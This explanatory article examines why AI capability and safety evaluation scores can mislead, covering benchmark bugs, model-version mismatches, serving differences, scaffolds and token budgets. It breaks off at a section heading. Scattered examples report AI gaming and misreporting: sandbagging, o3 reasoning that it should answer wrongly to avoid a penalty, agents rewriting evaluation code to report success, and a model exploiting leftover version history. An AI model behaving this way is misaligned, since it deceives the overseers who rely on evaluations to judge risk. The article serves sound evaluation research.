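# Threats to the validity of AI capability and safety evaluations

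## What makes an AI evaluation valid or invalid?

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a scoring rule to the output. Most evaluations today test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many test agents, which are language models that plan and act over many steps with little human help. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. A *safety evaluation* tests for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, and people use the result to judge risk.

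*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI) from the research organisation RAND, points out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all base their safety frameworks on evaluations. A model's performance determines which safeguards the company must apply, so a faulty score can lead to a wrong decision even when everyone interprets it correctly.

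### One task from prompt to score

τ-Bench Airline is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The company Sierra built it to measure how reliably agents handle customer service, and it has 50 *tasks*, each a single problem with its own criteria for success. Take a task in which a customer wants to cancel a flight. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a run of this kind into inputs, execution and outputs.

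The inputs are everything the agent is given before it acts: the airline's policy document, the agent's instructions and a list of tools. Some of this text comes from the benchmark and some from the *scaffold* (the prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent). The model's provider may also add its own system prompt, so it can take work to find out what text the agent received.

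During execution, a second language model plays the customer. The agent messages the customer or calls a tool, for example to look up the reservation. The reply or tool result goes into the agent's input, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The *grader* then decides whether the attempt was correct. On τ-Bench, it compares what the agent did with an answer key. In other evaluations, the grader may be a set of software tests, a matching rule, a person or another language model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so success depends on the database rather than the agent's closing message.

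The *harness* is the software that runs the tasks, hosts the database, passes the answer to the grader and writes the *log*, the full record of inputs, outputs, tool calls, errors and grading. Because a model's behaviour varies from run to run, the harness usually runs each task several times. The usual τ-Bench score, "pass^5", estimates how often an agent would succeed in all five attempts at a task. An agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

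An evaluation score depends on the model, scaffold, harness and grader together. Evaluators also adjust prompts, tools, budgets or training to bring out what the model can do, which is called *elicitation*. Different elicitation choices can produce different scores for the same model.

### Validity depends on the claim

Most of the terms for judging such a score come from the RAND working paper and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's glossary, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, defines a rigorous evaluation as one with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

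*Internal validity* is the extent to which a score is accurate within the test setting and free of methodological faults. The glossary lists ways to show it, including using large enough samples, repeating runs under varied conditions, closely inspecting what the model did, and keeping test data out of training. *External validity* is the extent to which a result predicts behaviour outside the test. Evaluators can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. *Reproducibility* is the ability to get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A reproducible result can still be wrong, because a grader with a bug will reject the same correct answer in every laboratory that runs it.

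*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The Code's glossary has no entry for it, and Paskov and colleagues treat it as a part of external validity. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two and illustrates the difference with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. One could claim that the system will also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. An evaluator can directly measure performance on the textbook exercises, and the olympiad results are reasonable evidence for that claim. Expert reasoning is an abstract ability that no single test can measure directly, and olympiad problems cover only a part of it.

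The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that nobody can call a benchmark valid without saying what it is supposed to show. They take this view from psychological and educational testing, where it is common but not universal. It is useful for AI because people constantly reuse old benchmarks for new purposes, and a test that fails to support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one.

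Agreed practices for evaluation are less developed than the definitions of validity. Paskov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no standards existed for these evaluations. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected candidate practices from fields such as statistics, psychology and biology. When the US standards institute NIST sought comments on draft guidance in early 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

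### From a score to a decision

Kirgis and colleagues describe the reasoning behind a deployment decision as a chain of inferences. People infer a capability from the score, then infer from the capability that the agent will be both useful in real work and safe to deploy. Their own study of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline shows how the inferences to capability and usefulness can fail.

Inferring capability from a score requires internal validity. The researchers found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In some, the answer key required a cancellation that the airline's written policy forbade, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This increase should be interpreted with care because the automated part of the search considered only failed runs. It could find tasks that wrongly fail good agents but would miss tasks that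 wrongly pass bad ones, so the correction was very unlikely to lower the score.

Even an accurate capability estimate may lack external validity, meaning that it may not carry over to real work. For example, real customers push for exceptions. On 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer did the same, GPT-4 Turbo gave in and broke the policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were roughly equal. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but the gap is large.

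A score alone also doesn't show whether an agent is safe to deploy. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error scores zero, and so does one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code. An agent can also take a harmful step on the way to a correct final answer. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to read the logs as well as the scores.

Whether a problem threatens internal or external validity depends on what the evaluator claims. Suppose a token budget (a cap on how much text the model may process) cuts an agent off halfway through a cyberattack exercise. If the evaluator wants to know what the agent is capable of, the score is wrong, which is a failure of internal validity. If the evaluator claims only to have measured this agent under this budget, the score is right, and the remaining doubt is about external validity, because attackers might not work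 under the same limit.

### Three sources of failure

According to Kirgis and colleagues, a valid capability test needs a clearly specified target, conditions that are necessary and sufficient for success, and a stable environment. Failures roughly match these requirements: the tested model or the statistical summary does not apply to the question, the test contains bugs, or the data change.

A result may not apply to the public model if the evaluator tested a different *checkpoint* (a version saved at another point in training) or if the provider runs it in a different *serving configuration*, with different numerical precision, context length or software. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 because they measured how often the model complied with harmful requests but did not cover a version with its safeguards removed. Anyone with the model's weights can cheaply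 train the safeguards away. A model may also recognise that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) or underperform on purpose (*sandbagging*). Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because scoring too well would bring a penalty.

Statistical summaries can also fail to support the claims drawn from them. An average over 50 tasks describes only those tasks, and applying it to a wider class of tasks requires further assumptions. In its report AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and argued for making the statistical model behind such estimates explicit. The more a summary condenses results, the more it depends on such assumptions. For instance, a *time horizon* reduces results on many tasks to one number: the length of tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they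 take skilled humans.

An evaluation can have bugs in its tasks, graders or harness. Anthropic describes tasks in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures time horizons. The tasks told agents to reach a stated threshold, but the grader required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instruction lost points to models that ignored it. Models can also get credit for a task through a gap between what it should measure and how it was built, which is called *evaluation cheating*. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents rewrote the evaluation code to report success.

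Test data can change after the answer key is written, or reach the model when it should not. According to Kirgis and colleagues, over half the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, changed in some way within a year. *Contamination* is a model's exposure to test tasks or answers, in training or during the test. Agents working on Cybench, a set of security challenges, found online write-ups containing the exact answers. Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts, which was a fault in both the harness and the data.

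### Which way the error points

Cheating and contamination raise scores, while broken tools, overly strict graders and refusals lower them, sometimes by a lot. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published computational results. The grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", some tasks were ambiguous, and others involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The 53-point gain therefore reflects both the repairs and the new scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues put the effect of the strict numerical grading at 17%.

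For a company choosing a customer service agent, a score that is too high does more harm than one that is too low, because it leads the company to buy a product that does not work. When the question is whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack, a score that is too low is worse. A false alarm leads to unnecessary safeguards or a delayed release, but a false negative can put a dangerous model into public use without protection, and a release may be hard to undo. A false negative also attracts less scrutiny, because a low score on a dangerous task looks like good news. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute nearly made this error on a cybersecurity test, because models had refused or quietly stopped engaging and the scoring counted this as inability.

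The EU Code reflects this asymmetry. Its appendix on model evaluations, in the Future of Life Institute copy, tells companies to minimise under-elicitation and to give evaluators the engineering support to find bugs and refusals that artificially lower capability estimates. In tests of safeguards, a high score is reassuring, so the dangerous error is a score that is too high. In both kinds of test, the faults that matter are those that make the model look safer than it is.

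### What a negative result is worth if the test may be broken

The general argument comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who were writing about physics experiments and other possible catastrophes. A report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. With X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

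P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and there is a one in a thousand chance of disaster when it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

The same reasoning applies to a test for a dangerous capability. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Before the test, the chance that the model has the capability is 20%. A sound test detects it 95% of the time and never raises a false alarm. There is also a 15% chance that the test is broken in a way that always returns a negative. For 1,000 such models, 200 of them dangerous, the expected results are:

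| | Test certainly sound | Test broken with 15% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with a negative result | 10 | 38.5 |
| Harmless models with a negative result | 800 | 800 |
| Chance of danger after a negative result | 1.2% | 4.6% |

In the right-hand column, 30 of the 38.5 missed models were given a broken test. A negative from a broken test carries no information, so the chance that the model has the capability stays at 20%. A negative also raises the chance that the test is broken from 15% to 18%. Ord and colleagues' formula then gives 1.2% × 0.82 + 20% × 0.18, or about 4.6%.

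When a test finds no danger, doubt about the test is a reason to think danger more likely, not less, because a test that always reports "dangerous" could not have produced that result. Ord and colleagues make a similar argument about very low estimates, to which almost any alternative is higher.

They also warn that the correction matters little when the estimated risk is moderate, but they are considering arguments that fail perhaps one time in a thousand. Faults in AI evaluations seem far more common than that. The 15% is still an assumption. Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline had errors, but a benchmark with many bad tasks can still detect something, and a test that detects nothing is the extreme case.

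Under these assumptions, perfect detection by a working test would lower the chance of danger only from 4.6% to 3.6%, while halving the chance that the test is broken would lower it to 2.9%. Repetition helps if the repeat can fail independently, as Ord and colleagues argue for risk assessments in general. A second negative result from the same possibly broken test lowers the chance of danger to about 3.7%, while one from a separate test of equal quality, with no faults in common, lowers it to about 0.9%.

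## Was the tested model the one people use?

A test can work well and still mislead if the tested model differs from the one people use. The name in a results table rarely shows whether they are the same. Companies add or remove a model's safeguards, keep training it while outsiders test it, and update it after release, often without changing its name. Other companies may host copies of it on different software.

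The EU's Code of Practice allows for this in its definition of "model". Under the glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one model can have many versions, which differ in their fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), their tools or their safeguards. A score can therefore describe the wrong system in several ways:

- An outside evaluator gets an early checkpoint, and customers get a later one.
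- The evaluator tests the model without safeguards that users will face, or with safeguards that an attacker will remove.
- The developer enters a variant tuned for a public leaderboard and releases a different one.
- A hosting company runs the published weights at lower precision or on faulty software.
- The provider changes the model behind an existing name and does not announce it.

Whether a mismatch matters depends on the claim. An early checkpoint is the right model to test when a company is deciding whether to continue training, but it is a poor guide to the finished product.

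### Two checkpoints called Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

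AISI later received a newer checkpoint. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the newer checkpoint finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed. AISI concluded that later iterations of one model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates of what the best models can do.

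The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence on its own. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the nine successes would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. AISI would have needed roughly 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. The Cooling Tower results are also inconclusive, since the same test gives 21% if the earlier checkpoint failed all ten attempts there. Ten runs of each checkpoint are too few to establish either that the newer one was better or that the two were equal.

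Pooling many benchmarks gives better evidence. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and treated the early and later Mythos checkpoints as separate models. It placed the later checkpoint about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5). The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5. The intervals for the later checkpoint and GPT-5.5 overlap, so the size of the gap is still uncertain.

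The shared name had already caused a public argument. Some commentators said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 and that Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI points out that they were not necessarily wrong, because several of the published scores came from the early checkpoint. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum, which hid differences between strong models. Anthropic gave the later checkpoint to its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software, so anyone who judged the partners' version by the early scores would probably have underestimated it.

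This problem is hard to avoid in pre-release testing. Evaluators can get more time by starting with a less finished model, but if they wait for the final version, they may have only a few days. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

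### Safeguards on or off

Developers protect a released model in at least two ways. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run *classifiers*, separate filters that block dangerous inputs or outputs. Some developers also keep a *helpful-only* version, which lacks the training to refuse. An ordinary version is still trained to refuse when its classifiers are off, so a report that a model had its "safeguards off" should specify which safeguards were off.

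Each configuration answers a different question:

| Version tested | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only version, classifiers off | What could someone do with this model if every safeguard failed? |
| Ordinary version, classifiers off | What could someone do after getting past the filters? |
| Public version, ordinary requests | How much help does a typical user get? |
| Public version, under deliberate attack | How hard is it to get round the safeguards? |

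A common mistake is to answer the question in the first row with a test from the third. Charnock and colleagues warn that the guardrails on a public model can hide the limit of its capability. An evaluator who sees only a poor final answer may not know whether the model lacked the capability or its guardrails held it back. Access to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before the answer) can help the evaluator tell which. Running the same tasks on a helpful-only version can also help, and the gap between the two scores estimates how much the safeguards achieve.

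The opposite mistake is to present a helpful-only result as a description of the product. A model that writes working attack code with its safeguards off may not give that code to a member of the public today. But the helpful-only result sets an upper bound that will still hold if someone finds a new way past the filters, while a low score from the protected version may not. For a model whose weights are public, the helpful-only result also comes close to describing real use, because users can remove the safeguards. The RAND researchers raised this objection to Meta's tests of Llama 3.

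Sharing unprotected versions widely carries risks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, and that leaked knowledge of the classifiers could help other attackers. They think companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and legal agreements.

The EU Code asks companies to give their evaluation teams the version with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate, and to report how the risk with safeguards compares with the risk from the fully elicited model. After release, a company that follows the Code also gives independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the counterpart of that version with the fewest safeguards. The main exception is for models that the company can show to be about as safe as one it has already assessed.

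### The same weights in different hands

Two services can start from the same weights and still produce different results. The weights are billions of numbers, and a provider can save memory and money by rounding each one so that it takes fewer bits to store, which is called *quantisation*. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next word. Once the model picks a different word, everything after it may differ too.

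Quantisation is a deliberate choice, but providers also make mistakes. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), lists bugs in the software that runs the model, changes to a provider's configuration, and errors in the chat template, the fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. If an evaluator sets up the template wrongly, the model receives text in a format it wasn't trained on and may perform badly for that reason alone. Providers also offer different context lengths for the same model, so a long document that fits on one service may not fit on another.

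Faults like these usually lower a score, so an evaluator may miss a dangerous capability that an attacker could use by running the same weights properly. The risk is greatest when evaluators host a model themselves, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the damage can be hard to see in an average score. For a buyer, the developer's published score may overstate the model's performance, because it may come from a well-run copy while the buyer's cheap provider serves a worse one.

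To detect any of this, or to find out whether two services run the same model, an evaluator has to compare many answers statistically. Two answers to the same question can differ even when they come from the same model, because models usually pick each word partly at random. Even with the randomness setting, called *temperature*, at zero, answers can vary because of the way a provider batches requests together.

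### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this. Their test compares an *endpoint* (the address through which a provider serves a model) with a trusted reference. For a model with public weights, the reference is usually those weights on the auditor's own machines. The test has six steps:

1. The auditor chooses a set of prompts. In the main experiments these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia text in five languages, and the model had to continue each one.
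2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference and ten from the endpoint, with the same settings.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same *token* (a word or part of a word). If the service returns only plain text, the auditor compares characters instead.
4. The auditor averages these counts. Let R be the average for two reference answers, E for two endpoint answers, and M for one of each.
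5. The auditor calculates D = R + E − 2M, which estimates the distance between the two sources.
6. To see how large D gets by chance, the auditor draws both sets of answers from the reference, recalculates D, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real D is larger than 95% of these values, the auditor concludes that the endpoint serves something different.

If both sources run the same model, a mixed pair is on average as similar as any other pair, so D is close to zero. Suppose instead that two reference answers agree at 4 positions on average, two endpoint answers at 6, and a mixed pair at 3. Then D = 4 + 6 − 2 × 3 = 4. The high E would mean that the endpoint's answers vary less than the reference model's.

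Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With ten answers per prompt, it detected quantised and watermarked versions with a median probability of 77.4%. (Watermarking adjusts the choice of words so that a provider can later recognise its own text.) It detected every swap between unrelated models but only about three quarters of the swaps between close relatives such as Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. It was poor at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia.

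In summer 2024 the researchers audited 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine providers, for four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights as a match. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The most expensive single test cost less than a dollar. These results are too old to judge any provider today, but they show that evaluators who used a hosted Llama model at the time had good reason to check it.

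A failed test means the outputs differ, but they may not be worse. On a set of coding tasks, how much two endpoints' outputs differed accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Some endpoints differed mainly in how they got answers wrong.

A pass is harder to interpret. Eight of the eleven failing endpoints failed on the Wikipedia prompts, and the other three gave themselves away only on coding or instruction prompts. Together AI disclosed that it used quantisation, yet all of its endpoints passed. Perhaps the audited endpoints did not use it, or perhaps the test missed it. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, a conflict of interest that the paper declares.)

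*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", services that offer access to well-known models outside the official channels. At one of three providers, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official ones on a mathematics and a science benchmark. A separate method, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers, supported this result, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *Real Money, Fake Models* cautions that passing the test does not prove a provider always serves the official model, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A dishonest provider might also recognise an auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

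The method needs a trusted reference, which is a problem for closed models because only the developer holds the weights. But the reference can also be the same endpoint at an earlier date, which makes the test useful for detecting silent updates. An evaluator can save a few hundred answers on the day of a safety test, collect a new set months later at little cost, and check whether the safety result still applies to the model offered under that name.

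### When newer models replace the tested ones

A result can go out of date even if the tested model doesn't change, because people move on to better ones. The careful experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens.

The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered this outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came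 from.

Four people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the language model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a small hindrance as well as substantial help.

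The low success rates reduced the trial's power to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language model group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore provides decent evidence against a very large effect but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

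The trial's results also apply to particular models. Participants began with the leading models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in June 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all without safety classifiers. The treatment changed during the trial, as GPT-5 was added on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. The paper came out in February 2026, half a year after the last session. For comparison, AISI estimated that month that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months.

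Laboratory help may not improve that quickly. How soon the finding becomes outdated depends on why the models helped so little, and the trial contains evidence for two explanations. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could fix that, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that already make fewer such errors. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that part of the difficulty was in manual skills that are easier to learn by watching, and a more knowledgeable chatbot would help less with those.

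If the 2025 models had clearly helped novices, that would still be a reason for concern about their successors, which are probably at least as capable. But a finding of little or no help does not show that the successors would also give little help. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

Repeating an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model is hardly practical. A company or government could run cheaper tests on each release and repeat the trial when scores on them rise substantially. The internet group's results would still be useful for planning the next trial, since the original planners greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed.

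### Keeping the result attached to the right model

The simplest protection is a detailed record of the test. The International Network's guide tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the settings, the exact version of the evaluation code, and whether safeguards were on and why. A product name alone is not enough, as the two Mythos checkpoints show. If a provider offers a dated version of a model, the evaluator should use it and record its full identifier.

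The guide also recommends a small trial run before the main evaluation, to check that the scores are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published results. A large gap is a reason to look for degraded serving, though the published score may instead come from another checkpoint or from a different scaffold and budget. Scores can also match when serving is degraded, because two faults can cancel out or a small sample can hide a moderate loss.

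Evaluators can repeat a test later only if the same version of the model is still available. Charnock and colleagues argue for stable access to a model even after its developer has replaced it. They add that independent replication makes it harder for developers to publish only their most flattering runs.

The EU Code covers both model versions and retesting. When a company assesses a model's risk, "model" means every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A company that follows the Code therefore cannot base its assessment on one well-protected version alone. When the Code compares one model with another, however, "model" means a single version, so it is clear what is being compared.

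Companies that sign the Code also agree to update their risk report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. A company that makes such a change deliberately must finish a full reassessment before putting the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.

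The word "materially" is the weak point because it leaves much of the judgement to the company. The European Commission's text also exempts a new model from some duties if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This depends partly on its benchmark scores being no higher, within a negligible margin of error. The Commission tells companies to allow a wide safety margin for measurement error in this comparison. They will need that margin because measurement error can be large. On AISI's simulated network, the success rate doubled between two checkpoints, but a standard test on ten runs of each found no significant difference.

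## How much does the test setup change the score?

An evaluator with the right version of a model still has to choose the prompt, tools, scaffold, reasoning length, number of attempts and token limit. These choices barely affect the score on some benchmarks but change it by tens of points on others.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares a model's efficiency with people's. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

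ARC Prize uses "harness" for everything between the model and the game, including the scaffold, and the important difference was in the scaffold. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when a conversation gets long, replaces older material with a summary (*compaction*).

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
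|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. Varying the effort changed the Standard score by up to 45 points and the Provider Adapter score by only 3, so an evaluator who studied reasoning effort on one harness would have learned little about its effect on the other. The higher score also cost less to produce, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

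OpenAI had complained about the Standard setup in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its point.

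Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Scaffolds and tools

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. GAIA is more typical. It is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds: a simple loop of reasoning and acting; a team of planner, actor and reviewer; and a planner followed by an executor. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6.

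The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that a software defect spoiled, and it shrinks to 14 points if those attempts count as failures. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold, but the results went against this, so the problem may persist as models improve.

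In coding, the effect on scores is often smaller. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, so a tight token budget could produce a difference in score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a larger gap on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

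Small samples can exaggerate the effect of the test setup. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's success rate by 27 percentage points on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench. That is a difference of four tasks, and noise from single runs could account for about two of them.

The choice of scaffold can also change which model ranks first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similar the rankings of the same models on the same tasks were under different scaffolds. Agreement was high on CORE-Bench Hard (0.85) and low on Online-Mind2Web (0.15), although the second estimate is very uncertain (the interval runs from almost zero to 0.58). On a benchmark like Online-Mind2Web, a leaderboard that uses one scaffold may be weak evidence of which model is better in general.

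### Token budgets

Evaluators cap the number of tokens to keep tests affordable. The cap made little difference when agents got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens, but newer models can make use of them. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private tests with much larger limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method so that agents could keep track of long runs.

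About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved with a budget of 10 million tokens but were solved with 50 million. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so the expense comes mainly from running many tasks many times. AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates and that it could not fully separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

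A token cap lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, on fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, AISI would have recorded no completions.

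The same token cap distorts time horizons. On AISI's cyber tasks, the best models' time horizon at 80% reliability rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The longer figure probably depends on extrapolation, since AISI had said in May that its longest task took 12 hours. Progress also looked faster at the larger budget. The trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

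Whether this holds outside cybersecurity depends on the benchmark. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
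| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Many published tests of software engineering benchmarks already allow several million tokens, so the small gains there can be consistent with AISI's claim that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software engineering performance by about 25%.

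AISI describes choosing a budget by testing several and finding the one with the lowest cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes). This suits a buyer, or an attacker who is short of money. For a worst-case estimate, the chosen budget may be too small, because a well-funded attacker might pay more for successes that a smaller budget can't achieve. Plotting the score against the budget is safer because it shows whether the score is still rising at the largest budget tested. If it is, the score is a lower bound.

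### One attempt or many

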